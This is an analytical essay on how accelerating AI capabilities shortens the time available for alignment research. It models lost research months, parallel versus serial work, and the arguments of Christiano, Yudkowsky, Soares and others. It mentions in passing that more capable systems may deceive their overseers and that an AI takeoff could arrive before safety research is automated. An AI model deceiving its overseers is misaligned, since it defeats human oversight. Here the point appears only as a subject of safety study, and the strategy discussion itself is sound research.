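# Lost time for alignment research as a cost of accelerating AI capabilities

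## What alignment research loses when AI arrives sooner

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Capabilities research is work on extending what the systems can do, such as writing software, running experiments and finding security holes. Both are under way, and many people in the field worry about which will succeed first, because a very capable system with the wrong aims could cause a catastrophe. In what follows, "the deadline" means the date by which alignment must be good enough to prevent such a catastrophe.

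The deadline for alignment research comes when AI systems reach some level of capability, and nobody knows when that will be. Acceleration means any action that brings the deadline forward by getting AI systems to that level sooner. A larger training run can do this, and so can a published method or a product whose success draws money to its rivals.

What counts as "good enough" alignment also changes over time. In 2014, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called on his field to build intelligence "provably aligned with human values", which *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes as an early form of the problem. Nielsen adds that aligning one system does not align the systems other people build, and that small teams can often outdo what took an enormous team a few years earlier. The most careful developer's success may therefore not be enough.

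University groups, nonprofits, government institutes and rival companies all do alignment research, and they work to the same deadline. If one company's release moves that deadline three months closer, each of them loses three months, even those with no connection to the company. People usually leave out this loss when they estimate how much risk an AI developer creates, because they look only at the danger from the developer's own models and subtract the benefit of its safety research.

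Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has acted as though speeding up other developers were harmful. It let METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, study its internal research for eleven weeks, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that full disclosure risked showing others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that METR worries about. He also called the material commercially sensitive, so Anthropic had a business reason to withhold it as well.

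There is good reason to doubt that any single company takes much time from alignment research by speeding up AI capabilities. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, favoured having the option of a coordinated slowdown, partly so that alignment research could keep up, but held that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change who leads. By the same reasoning, if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities anyway, the company that got there first may have reduced the time available for alignment research by very little.

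### Work that can wait and work that cannot

The harm from a lost month depends partly on whether more people could make up for it. For example, each room in a six-room house needs an undercoat, a night to dry, and a top coat. If a painter can put one coat on one room in half a day, a single painter needs six days to paint the house. Six, twelve, or sixty painters would all finish on the second day, because the undercoat still has to dry overnight. Painting is parallel work, which more people can finish sooner, while drying takes serial time, because the next step can't start until it ends.

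Suppose the owners decide to move in early. If they want the house in five days instead of six, a second painter solves the problem, but no number of painters could finish it tonight.

Research includes both work that can be done in parallel and work that must be done in sequence. Twenty teams can test one monitoring method on twenty models at once. But a team that must see how one experiment fails before it can design the next has to wait, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has used research of this kind to argue against capability work. The proportions are hard to know in advance, partly because when one step speeds up, a different one becomes the slow step. By Anthropic's count, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after which human code review became a bottleneck. Under Amdahl's law, a general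 rule from computer science, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole.

### The basic account

Let r(t) stand for the rate of safety progress, the amount of useful alignment work that the whole field completes in calendar month t. If the deadline is T months away, the work done by then is a sum:

S(T) = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T)

Accelerating AI by k months removes k months of alignment research before the deadline. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the field completes 50 researcher-years of useful work every month (one researcher-year is one person's research for one year) and the deadline is 60 months away. The total is 3,000 researcher-years. If the deadline moves three months closer, the total falls to 2,850, a loss of 150, or 5%.

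The sum simplifies in two important ways. First, it adds up researcher-years regardless of their order, which suits parallel research but is a poor fit for serial research, where each step builds on the last. 3,000 researcher-years squeezed into a single month would produce less than the same number spread over five years. Second, the example holds the rate constant, so every month is worth the same, but real rates change. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the workweeks the company's staff documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. Workweeks measure effort and are a weak guide to results, but if results rose nearly as much, losing a month like September would set back the company's safety work far more than losing a month like January.

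### Deadline shift, lost work and added risk

Arguments about acceleration often run together quantities that need separate estimates.

The deadline shift is the number of months by which an action brings the deadline forward. It depends on competition between developers, what rivals would have done anyway and how quickly methods spread. Estimates exist for particular releases, but this section takes the size of the shift as given.

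The lost work is what alignment researchers would have produced in the missing time, which is 150 researcher-years in the example above. A field a tenth of the size would lose only 15 researcher-years from the same three-month shift. The loss would be more than 150 if the field had grown by the time of the missing months.

The added risk is the increase in the probability of catastrophe that follows from not having that work. If P(S) is the probability of catastrophe when the field has done S units of work by the deadline, and L is the lost work, then

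added risk = P(S − L) − P(S)

Suppose that 3,000 researcher-years would leave a 20% chance of catastrophe and 2,850 would leave 21%. Losing those 150 researcher-years then raises the risk by one percentage point. The size of L alone doesn't determine this increase. The same loss would do no harm if 2,500 researcher-years were already enough to make AI systems safe, or if the problem needed 10,000, since 3,000 would have failed anyway. The loss does the most damage when the field is close to success at the deadline, so that a few more months of work would determine whether it succeeds.

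Two people can therefore agree on how far the deadline moves and how much work is lost, yet disagree about the harm. Someone who thinks ordinary engineering will mostly suffice will put the added risk near zero, as will someone who thinks current research is making no progress. The loss looks worst to people who believe alignment is hard but research is making progress.

### Differential technological development

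In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the wider idea "differential technological development". It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. Bostrom thought that a technology with large commercial potential probably can't be stopped, but that people can influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, who wanted to turn the idea into a policy principle, considered calling it "responsible innovation sequencing", which would have made the emphasis on order explicit.

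Applied to AI, the principle seems to imply that alignment research should stay ahead of capabilities. If we judge developers by comparing how much they contribute to each, one that adds two units of safety progress for every unit of capability progress would appear to be doing good.

One problem with such accounts is that people disagree about which technologies are protective and which are dangerous. Nielsen points out that a missile shield protects the country that has it but may make that country readier to strike first, and that even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting. He argued that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, and that getting it early would help against other threats such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Nielsen doubts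 that many people would call this differential development today, since a superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders.

Bostrom's argument is a fair challenge to anyone who complains of lost time. If the danger is coming regardless, alignment research loses something by its early arrival only if people would have used the extra time well.

Even if everyone agreed on which work counts as safety and which as capabilities, the two would still be hard to weigh against each other, because capabilities progress shortens the time left for safety research. Suppose a developer's own safety research adds 100 researcher-years, while its capabilities work brings the deadline three months closer. If the rest of the field completes 50 researcher-years a month, it loses 150, which is more than the developer added. If the field completes 20 a month, it loses 60, and the net effect is positive.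 The developer does the same work in both cases, but the result depends on how much research everyone else would have done in the lost months. The comparison also assumes that the developer's research can replace the lost work, which it can't if the developer contributed parallel research and the field needed serial time.

### How much capability one month now covers

A month matters more when capabilities change quickly. The usual measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes half the time. Anthropic estimates that this horizon now doubles roughly every four months, compared with every seven on the earlier trend. It cites Claude models that could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. These figures fit the January estimates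 in METR (2026), which put the doubling time at 196 days over the full series and about 131 days since 2023.

The difference between the two rates compounds:

| Calendar time | Growth in task length, doubling every seven months | Growth in task length, doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10% | 19% |
| 3 months | 35% | 68% |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |

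On the faster trend, if AI capabilities arrive three months early, the systems that alignment researchers face on a given day can complete tasks 68% longer than they otherwise could.

Later evidence points to a fast pace but does not provide a clean replacement for the four-month figure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR found that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At that rate, a gain that used to take twelve months takes a little over six. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each faster round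 leaves less time to verify a new model before it helps to build the next. METR's growth estimate covers only one company, however, and part of that company's gain came from catching up with competitors, which need not move the deadline.

METR's time horizon estimates depend on how long people take on each task, which is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the estimates to allow for this uncertainty. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. This is reassuring because the table uses only the doubling time. However, the doubling time itself could be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

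A more basic objection is that benchmark tasks are too tidy. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from company data that AI systems reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, and he had already adjusted the OpenAI figure upward. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied, which casts doubt on the estimated doubling time as well as the estimated horizon.

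OpenAI's figures are consistent with fairly fast progress at lower success rates. In March its agents completed an estimated 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. If the mix of tasks stayed comparable, the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as the older trend in the table, but it isn't enough to confirm the four-month trend. For work that requires 80% reliability, Naam's evidence suggests that even the table's seven-month doubling time may be too short.

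## Which months an acceleration removes

If a product released today brings the deadline forward by a month, alignment researchers lose the last month before the original deadline, not the current one. How much work the field loses also depends on whether the release makes the remaining months more productive.

Suppose the field completes 10 units of useful work this month, its monthly output will rise by 10 units every month, and the deadline is five months away. Without any acceleration, researchers will complete 150 units by the deadline. Now suppose a developer's discovery puts AI systems a month ahead of schedule, so the deadline arrives after four months.

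Output may have been rising because a new group of researchers finished training every month. A laboratory discovery doesn't speed up this calendar-driven growth. In that case, the field completes 10, 20, 30 and 40 units before time runs out, and loses the 50 units it would have completed in the last and most productive month.

Output may instead have been rising because AI systems were improving and researchers learned more from each new system than from the one before, which is capability-driven growth. The discovery gives researchers next month's systems today, so they complete 20, 30, 40 and 50 units. They lose only 10 units, a month's output at the present rate.

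| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 150 |
| One month's acceleration, calendar-driven growth | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | – | 100 |
| One month's acceleration, capability-driven growth | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | – | 140 |

Both kinds of growth are plausible. Students take years to become independent researchers, and organisations take time to learn whom they can trust. More capable AI systems, on the other hand, give researchers better tools and better things to study. They also alarm people who had ignored the problem, and some of them then fund research or do it themselves.

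The career of Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI until the start of 2021, offers some evidence for capability-driven growth. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system to produce the behaviour that people rate highly. In mid-2017 he tried it on language models, but the prototype didn't look promising enough to pursue at a larger scale. OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano then hoped that more ambitious methods, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, would start to give interesting results on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He later concluded that he had underestimated the scale these methods needed by a factor of about a hundred. He thought the best argument against the value of his early work was that researchers could have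 waited for better models and done something else in the meantime.

He expects the great majority of effective safety work to come when researchers have systems much closer to being dangerous, because those systems can show the failures that people worry about, such as deceiving their overseers. But in addition to better models, his team needed a good deal of software for training language models, which it had to build. Both of his target dates for the work were too optimistic by a factor of about two and a half.

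### The mixed case

A simple model can combine the two kinds of growth. Let the rate of safety progress be

r = a(t) · b(c)

where t is calendar time in months and c is the level of AI capability, measured in months of ordinary progress from today. If nobody accelerates anything, c equals t. The factor a grows at a steady rate g because of the calendar, and b grows at a steady rate h because of capabilities. The model multiplies them because a good tool is worth more to a large field than to a small one.

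Call today's rate r₀ and the rate at the deadline, T months away, r₁. Without acceleration the field completes

S = (r₁ − r₀) / (g + h)

Now let capabilities jump ahead by one month today. This has two effects. The field loses the month before the deadline, which would have produced r₁. In return, researchers have more capable systems in every month that remains, which raises their output by a fraction of about h and so adds about h × S. The loss is the difference between the two:

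loss per month of acceleration = r₁ − h(r₁ − r₀) / (g + h) = (g × r₁ + h × r₀) / (g + h)

The research lost per month of acceleration is a weighted average of the final and present rates of research. The final rate is weighted by the share of growth that comes from calendar time, and the present rate by the share that comes from capabilities. This average is exact for very small accelerations and a good approximation for a one-month acceleration if growth is gradual. The time left until the deadline matters only because it affects how much the rate rises.

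Take a field whose rate of progress will rise tenfold by the deadline. If all the growth is calendar-driven, one month of acceleration costs as much work as 10 present months. If it is all capability-driven, the cost is one present month. If a quarter is calendar-driven, the cost is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 1, or 3.25 present months. (A quarter here means a quarter of the growth rate. The calendar alone would multiply output by about 1.8 and capabilities alone by about 5.6, which together make ten.)

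In the earlier example, the field completed 50 researcher-years a month and the deadline was 60 months away. If its monthly output grows at a constant percentage rate from 50 to 500 over that period, it completes about 11,700 researcher-years. A month's acceleration then removes 500 of them in the calendar-driven case, 50 in the capability-driven case and about 160 in the mixed case. The loss ranges from 0.4% to 4.3% of the total.

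The discount for capability-driven growth shrinks as the deadline approaches. If the acceleration comes later, the rate at that time replaces r₀ in the formula. Halfway to the deadline, the field in this example works at 3.2 times its original rate, so a month's acceleration removes at least 3.2 months of research at the original rate, even if all the growth comes from capabilities. Just before the deadline, it removes about 10 such months, whatever the source of growth. A developer who defends an acceleration by saying that safety research will catch up has a stronger case early than late.

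The model also assumes that capabilities jump once and then continue at their old pace. Some accelerations raise the pace itself, as when a successful product attracts investment year after year. Researchers then spend less time at every level of capability, including the later levels, where they would have done their best work. If the work done per month rises tenfold by the deadline, purely because capabilities grow, each month this kind of acceleration takes off the deadline removes an average month's work. That equals 3.9 months of work at the present rate, instead of one.

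It is hard to tell from a field's growth which kind it is. During 2026, for example, OpenAI's staff put much more time into safety, but the company's models also improved. A chart of such figures shows g and h added together. Separating them would require finding times when capabilities jumped or stalled and checking whether safety research did the same.

### A week in 2018

Critics of RLHF say that it made AI systems more useful and so hastened dangerous ones. ChatGPT, the OpenAI chatbot that brought AI to much of the public's attention, relied on it. Christiano defended his work on several grounds, and in a footnote he added later, he considered the possibility that he had brought such public attention forward by a week. He didn't think this would be a major harm. He wrote that it might even have been a benefit, and that in any case the world was doing very little each week in 2018 to reduce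 the risk from AI.

In the capability-driven case, if the awakening and everything after it happen a week early, people go through the same sequence of reactions and discoveries, but the quiet period beforehand is a week shorter. Hardly anyone was working on the problem during that period, so very little work is lost.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2018, Christiano guessed that someone who got a year ahead in alignment research would be only eleven months ahead after five years, and eight months ahead after ten, because others would rediscover the same things. If he was right, losing an early week matters even less, since some of the work the field failed to do in 2018 would have lost its value by the deadline anyway.

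However, the argument is very sensitive to calendar-driven growth, for the same reason that it is attractive. The less work people did in 2018, the more the rate must have risen by the deadline, and the more work a lost week at the end represents compared with one in 2018. The table shows how much work is lost to one week's acceleration, in weeks of work at the original rate.

| Share of growth that is calendar-driven | Rate rises tenfold | Rate rises a hundredfold |
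|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 2 |
| 25% | 3.25 | 25.75 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| All | 10 | 100 |

If the rate rises a hundredfold, a calendar-driven share of just 1% doubles the loss, and a 25% share multiplies it by almost 26. So safety research must depend almost entirely on capabilities, not just mostly, for a week of acceleration to remove only a week of 2018's work.

The time it takes to train researchers is one reason to doubt that it does. In the 2018 interview, Christiano thought that good software engineers could pick up machine learning in something like months, and so could join in after an awakening. Researchers who can choose the right problem take longer to train. He also imagined a period of one or two years in which many people recognized a serious problem and scrambled to fix it. A student who started a doctorate at the beginning of that period would probably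 still be in training when it ended.

Institutions may be even slower to change. Christiano wanted AI developers to be able to make safety agreements and check that the others were keeping them. He said a company would find it very hard to prove its compliance without revealing enough of its research to benefit rivals, and he knew of no private company that had organised itself in advance to make checking easy. States making such agreements would need an unusual degree of insight into each other's companies. He thought it would be "incredibly cheap" to increase advance technical research by 10%, while a similarly large change in how people behave would be "a kind of epic project". Laws also take time, because a legislature has to draft and pass them and a regulator then has to hire people who can enforce them.

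A slow process need not defeat his argument if the acceleration also makes it start earlier. For example, an AI product might alarm the public and prompt a legislature to pass a law, which takes three years. If the alarm and the deadline both come a week early, the legislature still has as much time as before. The same goes for a student who takes up alignment because of the alarm. In the formula, their contribution counts as part of capability-driven growth, even though it takes years to arrive.

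Efforts that were already under way lose the week. Without the acceleration, a research group founded in 2017 would have had another week of experience and recruitment by the deadline. So would a standards body or a doctoral programme that began before the awakening. How much the loss of Christiano's week matters therefore depends on how much of the eventual safety effort began in response to the awakening and how much grew from efforts that predated it. In the interview, he argued that work done in advance could complement the later scramble, partly by setting up institutions that were ready to invest in safety.

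The argument also requires the public's awakening to AI and the deadline to move by the same amount. Suppose a popular product arrives a week early, but the competition it sets off brings the deadline forward by five weeks. Everyone who responds to the product then has four fewer weeks to work, and the lost weeks are late ones, when many people are working on alignment. If instead the public wakes up a week early and the deadline hardly moves, the field gains time. This must be part of what Christiano had in mind when he called the effect plausibly positive.

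*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the post to which Christiano added his footnote. It argues that the downsides of advancing capabilities are much higher than they may appear and that merely plausible arguments for doing so aren't enough. The reply has the stronger case on the point about 2018, because a claim that fails if 1% or 2% of growth depends on calendar time needs more support than a general impression that little was going on then.

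Christiano's conclusion that the cost is small may still hold, because he estimates the acceleration at only a week. If the rate of safety progress rises a hundredfold over ten years, the final week contains about 0.9% of all the work the field will do. In the model, a week's acceleration could remove at most that much, and would remove about 0.2% if the calendar-driven share is a quarter. If his estimate is right, the small size of the shift is a stronger reason to call the cost small than the low level of activity in 2018, which is a weak one.

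### Speeding up everything in proportion

Christiano also said in a 2018 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that speeding up safety and capabilities in proportion matters little for alignment. When asked what he would do if he couldn't work on AI, he was unenthusiastic about most research in mathematics and computer science for the same reason. His argument, which also underlies differential technological development, was that research that helps everything a little doesn't obviously change the order in which technologies arrive.

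His claim holds arithmetically as long as safety research speeds up in proportion to capabilities. A field that completes 50 researcher-years of work a month for 60 months completes 3,000 in total. If capabilities and safety research both go twice as fast, the field has only 30 months but completes 100 researcher-years in each, so the total is still 3,000.

Proportional acceleration requires more than capability-driven growth. When growth is capability-driven, better systems raise researchers' output only to the level it would have reached anyway once they had those systems, and the field still loses a month of research at today's rate. Under proportional acceleration, researchers do more per month at every level of capability, so they learn as much between one generation of models and the next as they would have at the slower pace.

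A single developer will find that hard to achieve. Suppose its work makes capabilities advance 10% faster and so moves the deadline from 60 months away to about 54.5. The whole field must then complete 55 researcher-years a month, instead of 50, to reach 3,000. If the developer does a tenth of the field's safety work, or 5 researcher-years a month, and nobody else speeds up, it has to double its output. Raising its safety research by 10%, to match its effect on capabilities, would add only half a researcher-year a month and leave the field about 245 researcher-years short.

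Even if safety work as a whole keeps pace with capabilities, some kinds of it may fall behind. Money and better software can speed up experiments, but they do much less to speed up passing a law or reaching an agreement between rival companies. A popular proposal is to improve the particular abilities that AI systems would need in order to help with alignment, such as philosophical and conceptual reasoning. *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* raises the concern that weaknesses in these abilities may also be holding back AI research in general. Today's systems handle messy conceptual questions badly and are unreliable when a task has no answer to check against, and a fix for either would probably help capabilities researchers too. Capabilities would then advance faster, leaving less time for everyone whose plans depend on having enough of it.

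The proposal could still have a net benefit. If alignment research depends on conceptual reasoning much more than capabilities research does, improving that ability will speed up alignment more, perhaps by enough to make up for the lost time. But the speedup would also have to make up for the time that the slow parts lose, which it can't do if the plan needs a treaty and there is no longer time to negotiate one.

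AI systems may also change the proportion by speeding up one kind of research sooner than the other. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does. It argues that capabilities researchers get clearer signals of whether something worked, and rely more on engineering and less on new insights. The forecast rests on about a week's thought and a model that its author calls highly uncertain, so the factor of ten deserves little weight. The reasoning is more persuasive, since a program can check a benchmark score but can't yet check whether an argument about a future system's motives is sound.

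If something like this happened, the months lost would be the most valuable ones. With capabilities research ten times faster, the last stretch before the deadline would take a little over five weeks instead of a year. At 50 researcher-years a month, the alignment field would have completed 600 researcher-years of work in that year. In the shorter period it would complete 60, or 180 if its own work became three times faster. To narrow the gap, the forecast recommends that researchers start building tools and benchmarks for automated safety research now, and that AI companies give safety researchers privileged access.

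## Research steps that must follow one another

If alignment depends on discoveries that build on one another, hiring more researchers may not make up for a shorter deadline. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew on this idea to doubt that economic growth was good news. "FAI" stands for friendly AI, his name for highly capable AI with goals that are good for people.

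Yudkowsky grew up believing that economic growth accounted for much of the difference between life in the Middle Ages and life today. But he expected that if people failed to build friendly AI, the most likely cause would be too little serial time. They would need a theory of how an AI system could keep improving itself without losing its original goals, and he thought this would take a long series of insights. Unfriendly AI seemed easier to put together from many people's separate contributions, and raw computing power would help it more. Growth pays for more researchers and computers on both sides, but it helps the project that divides easily more. Yudkowsky preferred a world where unfriendly AI was due in 2055 to one where it was due in 2035.

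He wanted to know whether a conscientious person should pass up chances to speed up the world economy. He wasn't proposing that anyone try to slow it, which he thought risky and unlikely to achieve much. In the comments under *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, he asked more exactly whether people would be better or worse placed to make AI friendly if the progress of the century to 2013 had taken ten fewer years, so that the world had reached its 2013 level of development by 2003.

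Wei Dai, a computer engineer, gave a reason to answer "worse" that doesn't depend on any research being serial. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, while people do 10 units a year on the first and 1 on the second. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If both efforts grow by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35 years. In both cases, only about 100 of the 2,000 units of work on friendly AI are done when unfriendly AI arrives. Growth doesn't change that amount in this example, but it removes about 65 years in which something else might have changed the odds.

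### Whether growth speeds up thinking

Katja Grace, who later co-founded the forecasting group AI Impacts, granted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but replied that growth makes research less parallel, not more. If the economy grows but the population doesn't, there are about as many researchers as before, and each gets more done in a working life. One person can then finish what would have taken several, without newcomers having to learn the subject from scratch. Self-driving cars, and even small improvements like better coffee lids, free up hours for research. Grace thought this was more like slowing down time than speeding it up.

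Christiano thought this was a strong argument. He wrote that growth hardly changes how many people work on AI at once, but lets each of them do a larger share of the whole project. That should help research that depends on one person's deep understanding. Yudkowsky would be right about the direction of the effect only if the number of people working at once mattered several times as much as the share each person does.

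The strength of the reply depends on why a serial step takes so long. Suppose a theorist spends 30 hours a week thinking and 20 on chores, and better tools halve the chores. She now thinks for 40 hours, so a step that would have taken three years takes two and a quarter. If the same growth has brought the deadline from twelve years away to nine, she can still finish four such steps in time. But the step may take three years because a new idea needs time to settle, or because a student must first learn the old theory well enough to see what is wrong with it. Saving time on chores won't help much in either case. Grace acknowledged that growth might not speed up thinking, though she didn't find this obvious.

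Her reply offers less comfort to an AI developer, whose discoveries can bring the deadline closer without giving alignment theorists any extra hours.

Christiano objected more broadly that Yudkowsky's conclusion required five things to be true together: that the future depends mainly on whether AI is friendly, that such AI is coming quite soon, that a theory of stable goals determines whether it is friendly, that serial depth is the main difficulty in finding this theory, and that 1% more economic activity in one year noticeably changes how AI researchers divide their work. He gave none of these better than even odds, and all five together less than 1%. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps, even a moon landing that has already happened. He merged two of the claims, dismissed another as irrelevant, and gave odds for the rest that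 multiply to about 50% to 66%. He considered the merged claim, about the need for serial theory, the weakest.

Some of this disagreement is about how 1% more economic activity affects research, which doesn't matter when a developer brings AI forward directly. The claim about serial theory still matters in that case, and other readers had doubts about it too.

The commenter jimrandomh thought semiconductor research was more likely than friendly AI research to be short of serial time, because it already had plenty of money and friendly AI had very little. Vaniver suspected that people see their own work as more serial than it is. A researcher can check this by asking whether two copies of herself working for six months would achieve as much as one working for a year, then asking the same about someone in another field. owencb pointed out that institutions such as peer review already let many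 people share work that looks serial, which has helped mathematicians explore new areas quickly. These comments give reasons to doubt the intuition that alignment research is serial, but they don't show that it divides well.

### Four chains of 25 years

In 2022, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares illustrated the argument with a hypothetical case in which aligning a very capable AI system takes 1,000 researcher-years. Researchers can divide 900 of these among themselves, as long as each has about five years to work. A group of 180 people could do this part in five years or, more realistically, 1,800 people could do it in ten, if a tenth of them worked on it correctly half the time. The remaining 100 researcher-years consist of four 25-year chunks. Four people can work on these side by side, but each chunk still takes at least 25 years.

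If AI is 26 years away, four people who start today will finish a year before it arrives, but none of them will finish in time if it comes two years sooner. This is true even if the work that brought AI forward also completed all 900 years of parallel research.

Adding up researcher-years hides this. After 24 years, the field would have done all 900 years of the parallel research and 96 of the 100 years of serial research, which is 99.6% of the total, but it would still have failed.

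In this model, the field can lose one year without harm because it had a year to spare, but it fails if it loses a second. Starting late is as bad as losing time at the end, so the field also fails, even without an acceleration, if nobody takes up one of the chunks for two years. Four suitable theorists today are therefore worth more than any number who join in three years.

One reader asked whether building capable AI might also require serial steps. If it does, a safety researcher who also advances the parallel part of capabilities research may not make capable AI arrive sooner, because developers would still have to wait for the serial part. Soares's argument against capabilities work is strongest if Yudkowsky was right that the work of building unfriendly AI is easy to divide, since nearly any contribution could then bring it closer.

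### Observation and theory

Soares thought some alignment research could be done in parallel. His clearest example was a kind of psychology for AI. If researchers had understandable systems and good tools for looking inside them, a large enough group of people could work out what a system was thinking. His clearest example of serial work was finding the right concepts for thinking about minds. He placed much of the field's current research in between. As a rule of thumb, he thought work was more parallel the closer it came to observing how today's systems behave, and more serial the more it depended on a good theory.

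He used history to explain why theory should take so long. He thought general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry needed someone to withdraw for several years and rethink the basic ideas. He also thought that fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts. A new generation learns the flawed version, becomes skilled enough to see the remaining problems, and is still young enough to find another approach. He saw this pattern in mathematical analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics. If alignment had to go through it three times, he thought five years wouldn't be enough however many people joined, and even 25 years would be fast.

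Quantum physics fits his account well in one respect. Max Planck proposed in 1900 that energy comes in discrete amounts, and for the next 25 years physicists had a theory that worked only in some cases. Werner Heisenberg, who published the first complete version of quantum mechanics in 1925, had not been born when Planck proposed this. But Erwin Schrödinger found an equivalent theory within months, at 38, so the field didn't depend only on young physicists.

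General relativity is evidence for shorter steps. Einstein had his first important idea for it in 1907 and finished in 1915, which is eight years, not 25. His friend Marcel Grossmann showed him the geometry he needed, which mathematicians had developed decades earlier for their own reasons. Einstein's work was serial, but it would have taken longer without other people's parallel work.

One reader objected that Soares had taken all his examples from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering often speeds up dramatically in wartime. A defender of Soares replied that the choice was deliberate. He argued that alignment wasn't an engineering problem because nobody yet knew how to align a very capable system even in principle, and that many engineers could work on it at once after someone had found the right framework. This is a fair answer if alignment needs such a framework, but we can't tell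 from the history of physics whether it does. Researchers developed RLHF, for example, without a finished theory of minds, though people who think a theory is necessary doubt that methods like RLHF will work on much more capable systems.

The past pace of mathematics may also be a poor guide to the future. According to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a summary of lectures by Christiano, AI has already automated mathematics and will automate AI research too. If AI systems can also find new concepts, a step that once took a generation might take much less time.

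### Researchers who do not "stack"

Soares has also argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team of skilled researchers can't finish in a quarter of the time by becoming four times as large. A talented newcomer with her own vision tends to start a new line of research instead of speeding up an existing one. Ten such people produce ten lines of research, each moving at roughly one person's pace.

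In a discussion of how to divide serial research, Nathan Helm-Burger didn't find this surprising. From his experience in universities, he estimated a chance of between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000 that two competent researchers would see a new problem the same way and get on well enough to make each other more productive. He thought that about ten new researchers had joined the field, too few to expect a match.

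If Helm-Burger's odds apply to each possible pair of people, a larger field should produce many more good matches. Ten people make 45 pairs, so the chance of at least one good match is between about 4% and 20%. A hundred people make 4,950 pairs, which should include between 5 and 25 good matches. The failure to stack that Soares observed could then be due to the field's small size, and growth would fix it. Helm-Burger's odds are only an impression, however.

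Helm-Burger also thought that research groups undervalue good managers, who can keep several strong-minded people working on the same task. In the same discussion, Brendan Long suggested relieving a theorist of everything except the research. Someone else could cook and mow the lawn, and experts could answer questions that would otherwise take the theorist weeks to look up. This applies Grace's point about coffee lids to one person, and it has the same limit, since it saves only the hours that the theorist wasn't spending on thought.

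Better communication could also help. In a discussion of the economics of AI published by Epoch AI, one speaker noted that writing and the internet had already made it easier to divide research among many people. He suggested that this improvement could become much faster if one larger AI system did the work of several separate employees.

Researchers can improve the odds by attempting the same chunk separately, even if they never speed each other up. Suppose that each attempt at one of Soares's four chunks is equally likely to take any length of time from 15 to 35 years, so that the average is still 25. If several people attempt each chunk independently, only the quickest has to finish in time. The table shows the chance that all four chunks are ready before AI arrives.

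| Attempts at each chunk | Researchers in total | AI in 26 years | AI in 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9% | 4% |
| 3 | 12 | 68% | 48% |
| 5 | 20 | 93% | 81% |
| 10 | 40 | Over 99% | 99% |

In this version of the model, adding researchers can make up for lost time, even though each attempt takes as long as before. Losing two years is a serious setback with 12 researchers but hardly matters with 40.

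That result depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If everyone gets stuck on the same missing idea, or learns the same misleading concepts from the same teachers, 40 researchers may be little better than four. Soares's account of history suggests this problem, because a whole generation inherits the flawed version of a theory. But his observation that researchers don't stack suggests more independence, because people who insist on their own visions are less likely to make the same mistake.

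### An uncertain deadline

In Soares's original model, losing two years prevents the field from finishing in time because he fixes both the deadline and the length of the work. In practice, nobody knows when AI will reach a dangerous level. Suppose the serial work still takes exactly 25 years, but the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time from 15 to 35 years from now. The field then has a 50% chance of finishing in time. If an acceleration moves the range two years closer, to between 13 and 33 years from now, the chance falls to 40%.

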